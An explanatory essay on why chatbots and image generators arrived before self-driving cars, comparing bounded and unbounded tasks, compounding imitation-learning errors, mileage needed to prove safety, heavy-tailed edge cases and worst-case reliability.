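# Do the methods behind chatbots and image generators carry over to self-driving and other open-ended tasks?

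## What makes a task bounded or unbounded

Chatbots, image generators and self-driving cars all depend on machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Chatbots and image generators became everyday products within a few years of 2020, while companies that had already worked on driverless cars for more than a decade kept postponing their launches. Educating Silicon's blog essay *On the ordering of miracles* (2023) discusses why advances in AI came in this order. When it was written, AI systems had mastered the board game Go and worked out the shapes of proteins sooner than experts expected, and good machine-made pictures and prose had arrived almost without warning. Driving, which looks simpler, was still out of reach after 15 years of well-funded work.

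Driverless taxis have since begun operating in several cities, but they came late. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) noted that the approval came a decade after early predictions of widespread automated driving had failed.

One common explanation is that writing and drawing are bounded tasks, while driving is unbounded. If that is right, the methods behind chatbots may do badly in cars, household robots and anything else that has to cope with an open world. If the difference is something else, such as the harm a mistake can do or the amount of training data available, the same methods may carry over well and only take longer to become safe.

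"Bounded" and "unbounded" have no standard definitions. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in their AI textbook that the full driving task is "extremely open-ended", because there is no limit to the new combinations of circumstances that can arise (Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*). *Why Henry Kissinger -- or anyone else -- shouldn't fear AI* (2018), a commentary reposted by the website Hot Air, used "unbounded" for business systems such as insurance claims, where new regulations and technologies keep changing the rules. A workable definition that covers both uses is that a task is bounded if its situations, consequences and standard of success are limited enough for training and testing to cover most of them. It is unbounded, or open-ended, if new kinds of situation keep appearing and the system's own actions change what it faces next.

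Many tasks are neither clearly bounded nor clearly unbounded. In chess, every move changes what comes next, but no new kind of piece ever appears. It therefore helps to break the distinction into parts.

### Seven properties

Variety is the part of unboundedness that most people have in mind. Engineers call a rare or unusual situation an edge case, and they call all such situations together the long tail. Each is rare, but together they make up a real share of what a system encounters. Many edge cases involve only ordinary things. Phil Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, gives the example of a person with one hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the pole is loose and the person is a construction worker, the car should stay stopped until the worker flips the sign to "slow". Any decent set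 of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain them in this combination.

Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, goes further and counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. This departs from ordinary usage but fits driverless cars' record better. School buses are common, yet Tech Brew (2026) reported that Waymo's driverless cars had trouble with them. The general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, a car trained only on sunny days faces a distribution shift when it rains.

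Tasks also differ in whether a system's actions change its later inputs. An image generator's picture of a horse has no effect on the next customer's request. When a self-driving car drifts towards the kerb, its next camera images are taken from nearer the kerb, and it has to steer from there. If its training data came from good human drivers, who seldom drift, the data may contain few examples of how to recover.

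Being able to check a result and being able to retry are separate properties, though they usually occur together. When a chatbot produces nonsense, the user notices and asks again, losing only a few seconds. A car in the wrong lane cannot retry. Educating Silicon similarly argues that an image generator that gives an acceptable result every second time is more than good enough, while a car that crashes on every second trip is useless. On this view, driving need not be harder than conversation in any absolute sense. A chatbot that had to be right 99.999% of the time would also be extremely hard to build, but most uses have not required that reliability.

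The argument holds only if someone checks the output. A reader who follows bad medical advice without checking it loses that protection, as does a company that runs faulty code without checking it.

Tasks differ in how much time they allow for computation. A chatbot can spend another ten seconds, or another minute, on a hard question, using the computers in a data centre. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, mostly with the computer it carries. The worst error is also more serious in driving, where a bad turn can kill someone, than in image generation, where the user can discard a bad picture.

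The last property is whether a machine can score success. The rules of chess determine who won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from every result. Some mathematics and programming tasks can also be scored automatically, because a proof checker or a test suite can check the answer. Driving can be scored only in part. Software can count collisions and run red lights, but Russell and Norvig's list of goals for an automated taxi also includes speed, comfort, low fuel use, little disturbance to other drivers and profit, and they note that some of these conflict. The UN regulation uses a competent human driver as its standard, and no program can directly compute whether a car meets it.

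Rated on all seven properties, five familiar tasks come out roughly like this:

| Property | Chess | Chatbot answer | Generated image | Robotaxi in a mapped zone | Driving anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of situations | Vast number of positions, fixed rules | Any text a user can type | Any description a user can type | Wide, but with limits on area, roads and weather | Wider, with no such limits |
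| Do actions change later inputs? | Yes | A little, through the user's next message | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Does a person check the output before it counts? | No | Usually | Usually | No; remote staff advise on request | No |
| Is a retry possible? | Only in a new game | Yes | Yes | Seldom | Seldom |
| Time limit | Seconds to minutes a move | The user's patience | The user's patience | Fractions of a second | Fractions of a second |
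| Cost of the worst error | A lost game | Usually small, serious if someone acts on it | Usually small, larger if it deceives | Deaths | Deaths |
| Can a machine score success? | Yes | For some mathematics and code | Hardly | In part | In part |

The chatbot's column doesn't fit the common explanation well, because its task looks at least as varied as the robotaxi's. As the middle rows of the table show, the chatbot's task is forgiving because a person checks the output, retrying is easy, and little happens in the meantime.

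The size of the input or output does not separate bounded tasks from unbounded ones either. A self-driving car outputs little more than steering, acceleration, braking and signals. A chatbot that chooses each of 100 successive word-pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^500 possible answers, far more than the 35^100 entries, or roughly 10^154, that Russell and Norvig estimate for a complete chess lookup table. A car's cameras take in an enormous amount of data, but so does any chatbot that accepts photographs and video.

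The fact that driving happens in the physical world also does little to explain why it is unbounded. Russell and Norvig's counterexample is a robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt. It is as physical as a car, but the lighting never varies, there is only one kind of part, and the robot can only accept or reject it. A program that scans online news for its customers has a much less predictable job, even though it operates entirely in software.

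Educating Silicon's own explanation used two quantities, the error rate users will tolerate and the amount of training data available. The first depends largely on properties already in the table, since people tolerate errors when they can catch them, try again, and come to little harm. The table leaves out the second. The internet supplied huge amounts of text and pictures cheaply, while driving companies had to build their collections from scratch, and data on robots handling objects was scarcer still. Data supply is a rival explanation to the bounded/unbounded account, because the tasks with forgiving users were also the ones with abundant data. Open-ended conversation at least shows that wide variety doesn't prevent fast progress when examples are plentiful.

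A task can also have little variety even when mistakes are serious. Educating Silicon suggested robot surgery as a case where mistakes are grave and data is limited, but a few hundred thousand examples might be enough if one prostate operation of a given type closely resembles the next. Motorway driving likewise varies less than city driving, so there is less to learn.

### Making a task more or less bounded

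Engineers can change these properties because they depend on how people set a task up. In driving, they do this mainly by defining an operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a driving system may operate. The draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe its system's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users it will meet, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Russell and Norvig had the idea in 1995, when they asked whether their imaginary taxi would work in Southern California or in Alaska and noted that a more restricted environment makes the design problem easier.

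In a 2024 conference talk, *AI in Open Worlds*, Thomas Dietterich described closed-world design. Engineers define the task and its domain, list the known hazards, set a margin of safety around each, and then find the best driving policy that respects those margins. The weakness of this procedure is that the list may omit hazards. Dietterich's example is the Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that a car may encounter even though no designer anticipated it. New objects like this can enter a mapped zone as easily as any other street.

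One further safeguard is the safe stop, which the engineering body SAE calls a minimal risk condition in its standard on driving automation. It covers where and how the vehicle stops when a trip cannot or should not continue. This is similar to a chatbot's option of declining to answer, but it doesn't always get the car out of danger. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes a car that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so the best it can do is stop in a live lane of traffic. Excessive caution is also a problem, since few people want a taxi that keeps stopping.

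The other device is remote assistance, in which human staff advise a driverless car when it asks for help. AVSC, an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, defines Level 4 vehicles, which include robotaxis, as needing no human intervention within their operational design domain. But Koopman calls current services a hybrid of computer and human driver, and argues that the staff are essential to safety. If Koopman is right, people are handling some of the open-ended situations that the car appears to handle alone.

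All these devices work only if the car can detect when it is in a situation it can't handle, which is itself a hard problem. Koopman notes that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident on edge cases. Dietterich's account of image classifiers suggests this is because they mostly detect when familiar features are missing, not when strange ones are present, so a classifier shown an elephant with wings would still label it an elephant.

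A task can also become less bounded when a system moves from the laboratory to the field. Dietterich and colleagues built a system to identify freshwater insects, which are counted to detect pollution in streams. Entomologists collected 100 specimens of each of 54 kinds, and the classifier named them correctly about 90% of the time. But the United States alone has about 1,200 species, and field samples also contain leaves and rubbish. The team estimated that the system would mistake about 20% of unfamiliar specimens for one of the 54 kinds and reject about 20% of the specimens that did belong to them. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone solved that problem.

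Chatbots have moved the same way by design. A chatbot with tools to send email, change files or spend money becomes an agent, even though the underlying model may be unchanged. Its actions alter the situation it must respond to next. The user no longer reads each step before it takes effect, and some steps, such as a payment or a deletion, cannot be undone by trying again.

### Older versions of the distinction

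Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, drew a similar distinction between well structured and ill structured problems. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon (1973) listed six conditions for a well structured problem. First, there must be a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. The next three conditions are that the solver can represent every state of the problem, every move between states, and all the knowledge it might acquire. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the world, the solver must have a completely accurate model of what those actions do. Sixth, all of this must take only a practical amount of computation.

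Hardly any task qualifies as well structured. Simon argued that even chess is well structured only "in the small", while a player considers one move. Over a whole game it is ill structured, because real moves are irrevocable and often have consequences that the player did not foresee. A robot in a real environment faces the same problem to a greater degree, because its internal model leaves out most of the detail and it must keep revising that model as unexpected things happen.

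Simon concluded optimistically from this that the boundary is vague, that perhaps only the size of the relevant knowledge separates the two kinds of problem, and that methods that work on one should extend to the other without any new kind of component. This is an early form of the view that chatbot methods will carry over to self-driving cars. Two points in the paper qualify his conclusion. Simon left perception outside its scope, while granting that dealing with a given external environment is orders of magnitude harder than searching a memory of one's own design. Also, a robot that learns from surprises has to survive them, so the severity of its worst possible error still matters.

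Russell and Norvig replaced the single contrast with five properties of a task's environment: whether the agent can sense everything relevant, whether its actions have certain results, whether each episode is independent of the others, whether the environment stays unchanged while the agent decides, and whether the possible inputs and actions form a limited, distinct set. Taxi driving meets none of these conditions. Chess without a clock meets all but the third, because its moves are not independent. A later version of the comparison, in the National University of Singapore's *Environment types*, adds whether other agents are present, as they are in both chess and driving.

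Russell and Norvig's scheme explains why driving is harder than chess, but it is little help in understanding chatbots. Medical diagnosis and the control of an oil refinery, like driving, get a no on all five criteria. An interactive English tutor, the closest thing to a chatbot on their list, differs from the taxi only in using distinct symbols. The criteria leave out how serious an error is and whether the system can try again, which are the points on which a tutor and a taxi differ most.

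In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) looked at the system's ability instead of its surroundings. Local generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats and dogs. Broad generalization means handling a whole field of activity, including situations the system's creators could not have foreseen. Extreme generalization means handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with old ones. Chollet's examples of the broad level were a domestic robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen and a Level 5 car, which can drive itself anywhere. Because the definition depends on what the creators foresaw, a car that behaves well near a school bus by following a special rule for school buses reflects its engineers' generalization, not its own.

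In 2019 Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. That assessment is now out of date, but the levels are still used. In May 2025 *The Fiction of Generalizable AI*, a Mind Matters essay, used them to rate progress towards real generalization as "nil", though later systems have made that judgement out of date too. Chollet listed personal assistants alongside Level 5 cars and domestic robots as applications that need flexibility. On his scale, an assistant that can deal with whatever people ask was the same sort of problem as a car that can deal with whatever happens on the road.

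### Four things that might carry over

The claim that chatbot methods work for driving can mean at least four things, and evidence for one only weakly supports the others.

The question of whether these methods carry over may concern architecture, the internal layout of the network. Most chatbots use a transformer, a neural network that takes in a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and calculates for each one how much weight to give the others. Tokens can stand for fragments of words, patches of an image or the positions of cars. Many image generators use diffusion, in which engineers add random noise to pictures and train a network to remove it. The trained network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a description, until a new picture remains. The same procedure can turn noise into a trajectory, the planned or predicted path of a vehicle or person over the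 next few seconds.

The difference between bounded and unbounded tasks may concern pretrained knowledge, which is what a network has already learned from other material. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A VLM adapted to output movements for a robot or car is called a vision-language-action model (VLA). Such models are often too slow for a vehicle, so developers may use distillation, which trains a small, fast model to reproduce the behaviour of a large one. Dietterich expected foundation models to change the open-world problem without removing it. A Onewheel electric skateboard would still be new to the model, but the model should at least have the features to represent it as something distinct. The model's pretrained knowledge may also be unreliable.

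A third meaning covers training methods and scaling behaviour. A language model learns by next-token prediction: it reads a text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplied together, these give the probability of the whole text,

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}),

and training adjusts the network until real text scores as high as possible. To write, the model picks a token from its own prediction, adds it to the text and repeats. The counterpart in driving is imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce the recorded actions of human experts. Developers can do this for one component at a time or use end-to-end training, in which error signals pass through the whole system, from sensor input to driving decision.

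Scaling behaviour is how results improve with more data and computation. Educating Silicon's rule of thumb for language models is that halving the avoidable part of the prediction error takes about ten times the data and a hundred times the computation. Other fields have similar laws with different numbers. But a steady fall in prediction error does not always mean a steady fall in failures at the task. A model that gets steadily more letters right will spell hardly any words correctly for a long time, and then quite suddenly many.

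The fourth meaning is reliability, and how reliable a model appears depends heavily on the kind of test. An open-loop test compares a model's output with a recording, and the output doesn't affect what happens next. In driving, the model sees a recorded stretch of road, proposes a trajectory, and gets a score for how closely it matches what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, on a real road or in simulation, the model's actions change the situation it then has to handle. Some simulators now use a world model, which predicts or generates how a scene develops, often in response to actions. A small steering error lowers an open-loop score only slightly, but in a closed-loop test it can grow, because each new decision starts from the position that the last one left.

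Skill at one task predicts skill at similar tasks less reliably in AI than in people, as The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* argued. A person who can clearly explain what is happening at a busy junction can usually be expected to know when to wait, but whether a model knows this has to be tested separately.

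## Missed forecasts and the statistics of rare events, to 2022

Neural networks could steer a vehicle decades before they could hold a conversation. At the end of the 1980s, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and laser range finder readings as input, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 steering directions. After training on 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads, it steered the van along a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. Training took half an hour, whereas the university's vision and navigation groups had spent many months tuning conventional image-processing programs to reach a similar standard.

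A later version learned from a human driver instead of drawings. Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that the network needed less than five minutes of watching a person drive. It then drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile, until it reached the end of the road or a difficult intersection.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a series of public contests for driverless vehicles. In the first, a 2004 desert race, no vehicle covered even eight miles of the roughly 140-mile course. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and in 2007 six teams completed a course of mock city streets with moving traffic. Google recruited several veterans of these contests and started its own driverless-car project in 2009.

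The chipmaker NVIDIA then repeated ALVINN's experiment with a modern network and an ordinary car. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, used about 72 hours of recorded driving to train a network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the network steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove ten miles of motorway without help. In simulation, the team counted each human intervention as six seconds of lost autonomy. By that measure, 98% autonomy means one intervention about every five minutes.

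Progress was quick, and by mid-2020 a successor could steer for about 500 km on highways between interventions, according to NVIDIA's *Researching and Developing an Autonomous Vehicle Lane-Following System*. NVIDIA still recommended it only as part of a larger system with other sensors and maps.

Many people extrapolated from demonstrations like these. By 2015 several companies had announced that they would mass-produce driverless cars before 2020. A 2016 *New York Times* article opened with "Autonomous cars have arrived." Marcus later cited it in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* as an example of the mood. In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have a high-volume, fully autonomous car in commercial ride service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk told Tesla's investors he was very confident the company would have robotaxis the following year.

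Tesla ended 2020 without any driverless taxis. Ford closed Argo AI, the driverless-car company it had funded with Volkswagen, in October 2022. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) argued that failures of an immature system are to be expected, and that the lesson of Tempe was to make sure the safety driver is paying attention and has time to react. By 2022 driverless taxis were carrying passengers in parts of a few cities, but no carmaker was selling a car that didn't need a human driver.

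The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had been warning about this for years. In a 2021 Carnegie Council interview, *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning*, he said self-driving cars were about five years behind schedule. He pointed out that people had been making driving demos for 30 or 40 years. Keeping to a lane, he said, is an easy problem that enough data will eventually solve, but judging when to change lanes is much harder. Optimism and money explain some of the bad forecasts. Fairly simple mathematics, much of it available before the deadlines passed, also explains why a good demonstration is such weak evidence of when a product will be ready.

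### How small mistakes grow

Good drivers seldom drift, so recordings of them give a network few examples of how to recover. Pomerleau noticed this at the start and used software to create the missing views from near the edge of the road. The software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 cm, and adjusted the steering direction to match. A quarter of a century later, NVIDIA did much the same with two extra cameras, mounted to the left and right, and steering labels that would return the car to its proper place within two seconds. This works because a shifted view of an empty lane is easy to compute. The scene that follows a misjudged gap in traffic is much harder to simulate, since the other drivers would have reacted too.

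Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the problem can get. Suppose a task lasts T steps (its horizon), and a bad step costs at most 1. Suppose also that, in the situations the human expert met, the trained system makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps. If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the system would make about Tε of them in the whole task. Because they do have an effect, the extra cost compared with the expert can reach

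T × Tε = T²ε.

The second factor, Tε, is an upper bound on the chance that the system makes any mistake. The first, T, is an upper bound on the number of steps it gets wrong if it does. One mistake may take the system somewhere its training data never covered, and in the worst case it then gets every remaining step wrong.

At ten decisions a second, one minute of driving takes 600 steps. If the system errs on 1 in 10,000 steps and its errors don't compound, it makes an average of 0.06 mistakes in that minute, or one about every 17 minutes. With the worst compounding, the expected number of bad steps in that minute is 600² × 0.0001 = 36. For a two-minute drive, the first figure doubles to 0.12 and the second quadruples to 144.

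The figure of 36 requires the system's mistakes to fall at the very start of the drive, so that all 600 steps go wrong. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also quote an exact formula from an earlier example of sequence prediction, in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

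With the same numbers, this gives about 17. A sequence in which every symbol should repeat the one before it behaves this way, because one slip makes every later symbol wrong until a second slip happens to reverse the first.

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The developers first train a system on the expert's driving. Then they let the system drive, record the situations it gets into, and ask the expert for the right action in each. They add these answers to the original data, retrain on all of it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the training data contains the situations that the system's own mistakes produce, including the view from near the edge of the road. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, and on Super Mario Bros., where it did better than earlier methods.

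With DAgger, the extra cost grows in proportion to the horizon T, as uTε. The factor u is the most a single mistake can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in the situations the system itself reaches, which may be higher than the rate in the situations the expert reaches. If the expert can always put things right at a cost of 5 steps, and the error rate stays at 1 in 10,000, the expected extra cost of the one-minute drive is 5 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.3 instead of 36.

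DAgger's advantage depends on u, which measures how much harm a single mistake can lead to. A car that has drifted 30 cm can recover easily, but one that has pulled out in front of a lorry may not recover at all. In that case u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears. DAgger also requires letting an unreliable system make mistakes, which is harmless in a video game but not on a public road. A test car with a safety driver is a partial substitute, because each takeover shows what the human did in a situation that the car had created.

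A chatbot also builds on its own output, so its errors can compound as a self-driving car's can. Later theory suggests that text is still the easier case. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied plain imitation with logarithmic loss, the measure used to train language models, which penalises a system more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. They proved that, even without expert corrections, the system's shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps, T, provided that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation and the system uses one set of rules throughout. If the total possible reward does not increase with the number of steps, the shortfall need not grow at all. Their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game were consistent with these results. The proof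 assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, and the shortfall can still grow quadratically when experts vary their actions.

For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the worst-case error grows much faster than quadratically. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a system that would settle down if left alone. A model almost never chooses exactly the right steering angle, whereas it can choose exactly the right word, so most steps in a text may contain no error. The proof uses two possible systems, and the learner cannot determine from the expert's recordings which one it faces. If it copies the expert well enough to match the recordings, it applies corrections that stabilise one system but destabilise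 the other.

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran a simulation on a system constructed as a worst case. Ordinary imitation accumulated large errors within 30 steps. A diffusion model that generated the actions did better, especially when it generated four or eight actions at a time and carried them all out. Leaving the controls alone eventually beat all of these methods, because the system was stable. The walking robot in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such growth in errors. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation works well if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations. Pomerleau's shifted images gave ALVINN some of that spread.

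Compounding error is therefore a real difference between writing and steering, but it comes largely from the form of the output and has known remedies. It would affect a car on an empty test track as much as one in a city, so it can't be the main reason self-driving on open roads took so long.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

A developer who has solved the steering problem still has to show that the car is safe enough to release. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show this through test driving alone. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 crash deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles.

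The simplest case is a fleet that never has a fatal crash. Let F be the probability of a death in any one mile, so that R = 1 − F is the probability of getting through the mile without one. The probability of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below the benchmark, the fleet must drive so far that a car exactly as dangerous as the benchmark would have only a 5% chance of the same clean record:

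Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).

With F = 0.0000000109, ln(R) is almost exactly −0.0000000109, and ln(0.05) is about −3.0. Dividing the second by the first gives n ≈ 275 million miles, roughly three times the average distance human drivers travel per death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it.

That is the best case, because if a single death occurs during the test, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, requires data from about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years to drive. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015, less than half of one percent of the smallest of these distances.

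More common events take fewer miles to measure. Drivers reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, and about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. A company could therefore collect good evidence on ordinary crashes fairly early and still know almost nothing about deaths. Kalra and Paddock also point out that safer cars need longer tests, because the events used to measure their safety become rarer.

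*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a paper from the engineering body SAE, reviewed estimates by RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which ranged from 5 billion to 30 billion miles depending on the improvement they were meant to show. It criticized all three for relying on the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not apply to the 275-million-mile figure, because that calculation uses only the probability of a run without failures.

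Other limits of the formula are harder to get around. It treats all 275 million miles as trials of one unchanging car, but Koopman (2025) noted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate the experience collected before it, and so could every change in the surroundings. The human benchmark also varies a good deal with the circumstances, and even the national average changes. In 2024 it was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would cut the requirement to about 250 million miles.

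Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release, and that regulators would have to act under uncertainty. This did not show that the cars were unsafe, and developers could still collect the evidence after a limited launch. Commercial fleets came to approach the required distances this way in the mid-2020s.

### Why testing does not use up the tail

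The RAND calculation treats all deaths alike, whether 50 crashes have one cause or 50 different causes. The difference matters a great deal to the engineers who have to prevent the next crash, and a small example in Koopman's NASA talk shows why.

Koopman estimates that a billion miles is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and engineers test it for a billion miles and fix every kind of surprise that turns up, how much safer the car becomes depends on how many kinds there were.

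| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind turns up once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds met in 1 billion test miles | Practically all, about 10 times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | With luck, no surprises left | 1.01 million |

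In the second case, the engineers have fixed about a thousand faults, but the rate of surprises has fallen by only 1%. To halve that rate, they would have to encounter half of the kinds of surprise, which would take about 69 billion miles. The two cars had identical records before the test. How often surprises repeat is an early sign of which car a company has. In the first case, nearly every surprise after the first few hundred million miles would be a repeat. In the second, a billion miles would bring about a thousand surprises, of which only about five would be repeats.

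The second column describes what statisticians call a long tail, or heavy tail. Koopman compares the problem to studying a lottery by collecting a million tickets. About one in 292 million US Powerball tickets wins the jackpot, so the sample will almost certainly not include a jackpot winner, even though the jackpot is why people buy tickets. Fatal crashes are rare in the same way.

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never reach acceptable safety. Simulation and closed test tracks don't solve the problem by themselves, because they test only what someone has already thought of. Koopman proposed that a car should detect surprises and stay safe while it works out what to do.

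The example depends on two assumptions. The first is the number of kinds, which nobody knew. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one slide of the talk. There has since been some evidence on a related question, the distribution of risky behaviour. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a shifted power law, a formula with one or two parameters, predicts the tail of risky driving behaviour well in recordings of human and automated driving from several continents. Power laws fall off slowly, so this supports the idea of a heavy tail. The regular shape also helps a little, because engineers can use less rare events to estimate how often the rarest ones happen. But the result describes how risky behaviour gets and doesn't count the kinds of situation that lead to it.

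The second assumption is that each fix works for only one kind of surprise. Suppose instead that the 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families, and that a fix for one member works for its whole family. Then each family turns up once in 100 million miles, and the second car is as easy to repair as the first. Whether testing steadily reduces the number of rare surprises therefore depends on how the system generalizes as well as on the road. A car whose engineers write a special rule for each new object belongs in the second column of the table. A car whose network learned from one mattress in the road to avoid every large unfamiliar object would be much closer to the first column.

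### Marcus's argument about outliers

Marcus doubted that neural networks could generalize in that way. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argued that machine learning does badly on outliers, meaning cases too far from its training examples, and that this explains the failures of both driverless cars and chatbots. His driving example is a crash into an overturned double trailer. He quotes Koopman's explanation that the system had not been trained on pictures of such a thing and so could not identify it, although any person would have seen that something big was blocking the road.

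The argument goes back to Marcus's work on small networks in the 1990s. He distinguished interpolation, which is generalizing to new cases close to known examples, from extrapolation, which is generalizing to cases further away. Networks interpolate well, but his made repeated elementary errors when they had to extrapolate. He told Carnegie Council that people had overestimated the networks because they had only seen them interpolate.

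Marcus's favourite illustration is the English past tense. A child who knows the rule "add -ed" can apply it even to a verb that sounds like nothing the child has heard before. Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the mind uses a rule for regular verbs and something more like a neural network for irregular ones such as "sing" and "sang". Marcus wants cars to combine the two in the same way. An abstract rule against driving into big things should stop a car from hitting a trailer, even if it has never encountered one lying at that angle.

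Marcus had applied this to forecasts as early as 2016, in an interview that he reprinted in 2023. He said that driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain and anything new, and might not cope with New York's style of driving. A person who has seen few parades can still recognize that there are many people about and wait, but a car might try to interpret the crowd as individual pedestrians and get confused. In 2023 he conceded that snow and rain had become less of a problem. Some of the outliers of 2016 had thus become ordinary cases, as they should if companies gather more data, but he held that the supply of new ones was unlimited.

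Marcus's argument predicted the course of driving up to 2022 better than the carmakers' announcements did, but it gives no measure of how far a situation must be from the training data before a network fails. An overturned trailer differs greatly from an upright one in its pixels, but the two are nearly the same under a description such as "large solid object across the lane", and a network using that description would need only interpolation to avoid the trailer. It might learn such a description from other data, without anyone writing the rule by hand. Marcus held that networks have no good way of acquiring abstractions that are general enough, a claim that experiments on models with broader training can test. His wider prediction, that the industry would collapse because of outliers, has not come true, and later systems cope with far more unfamiliar problems than he expected.

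The outlier argument also doesn't explain by itself why chatbots arrived first, since Marcus thinks they have the same fault. Like Educating Silicon, he explains their earlier arrival by the consequences of errors. He said in 2021 that AI had so far been useful mostly where it didn't need to be very reliable. His example was a shop's software that recommends the wrong book, which costs the customer $25 at most.

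### Average case and worst case

Vance quantified that last point in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vance's main explanation for the slow progress of self-driving cars is that machine-learning benchmarks measure a model's average performance, while driving requires a system to match people's worst-case performance.

Average-case tests can hide large differences in reliability. MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, has only 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, and the best models get about 99.9% right. It can't distinguish a model that fails once in a million times from one that fails once in a billion. The most reliable text model that Vance cited came from Redwood Research, which was working specifically on worst-case behaviour, and it failed about three times in 100,000.

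Human drivers, by comparison, have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, that is one fatal error in

100 × 100,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 decisions,

or a reliability of 99.99999999%. (The post prints one nine too many.) Redwood's model, at three failures in 100,000, failed about 300,000 times as often. Vance expected machines to get there in the end, but thought that each further nine would typically cost another unit of engineering effort, an idea that Andrej Karpathy, who once led Tesla's self-driving software, later called the "march of nines".

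The estimate is consistent with the RAND calculation. Confirming a failure rate of one in 10 billion decisions with 95% confidence takes about 30 billion decisions without a failure, or 300 million miles at 100 decisions a mile. No benchmark at the time was close to that size.

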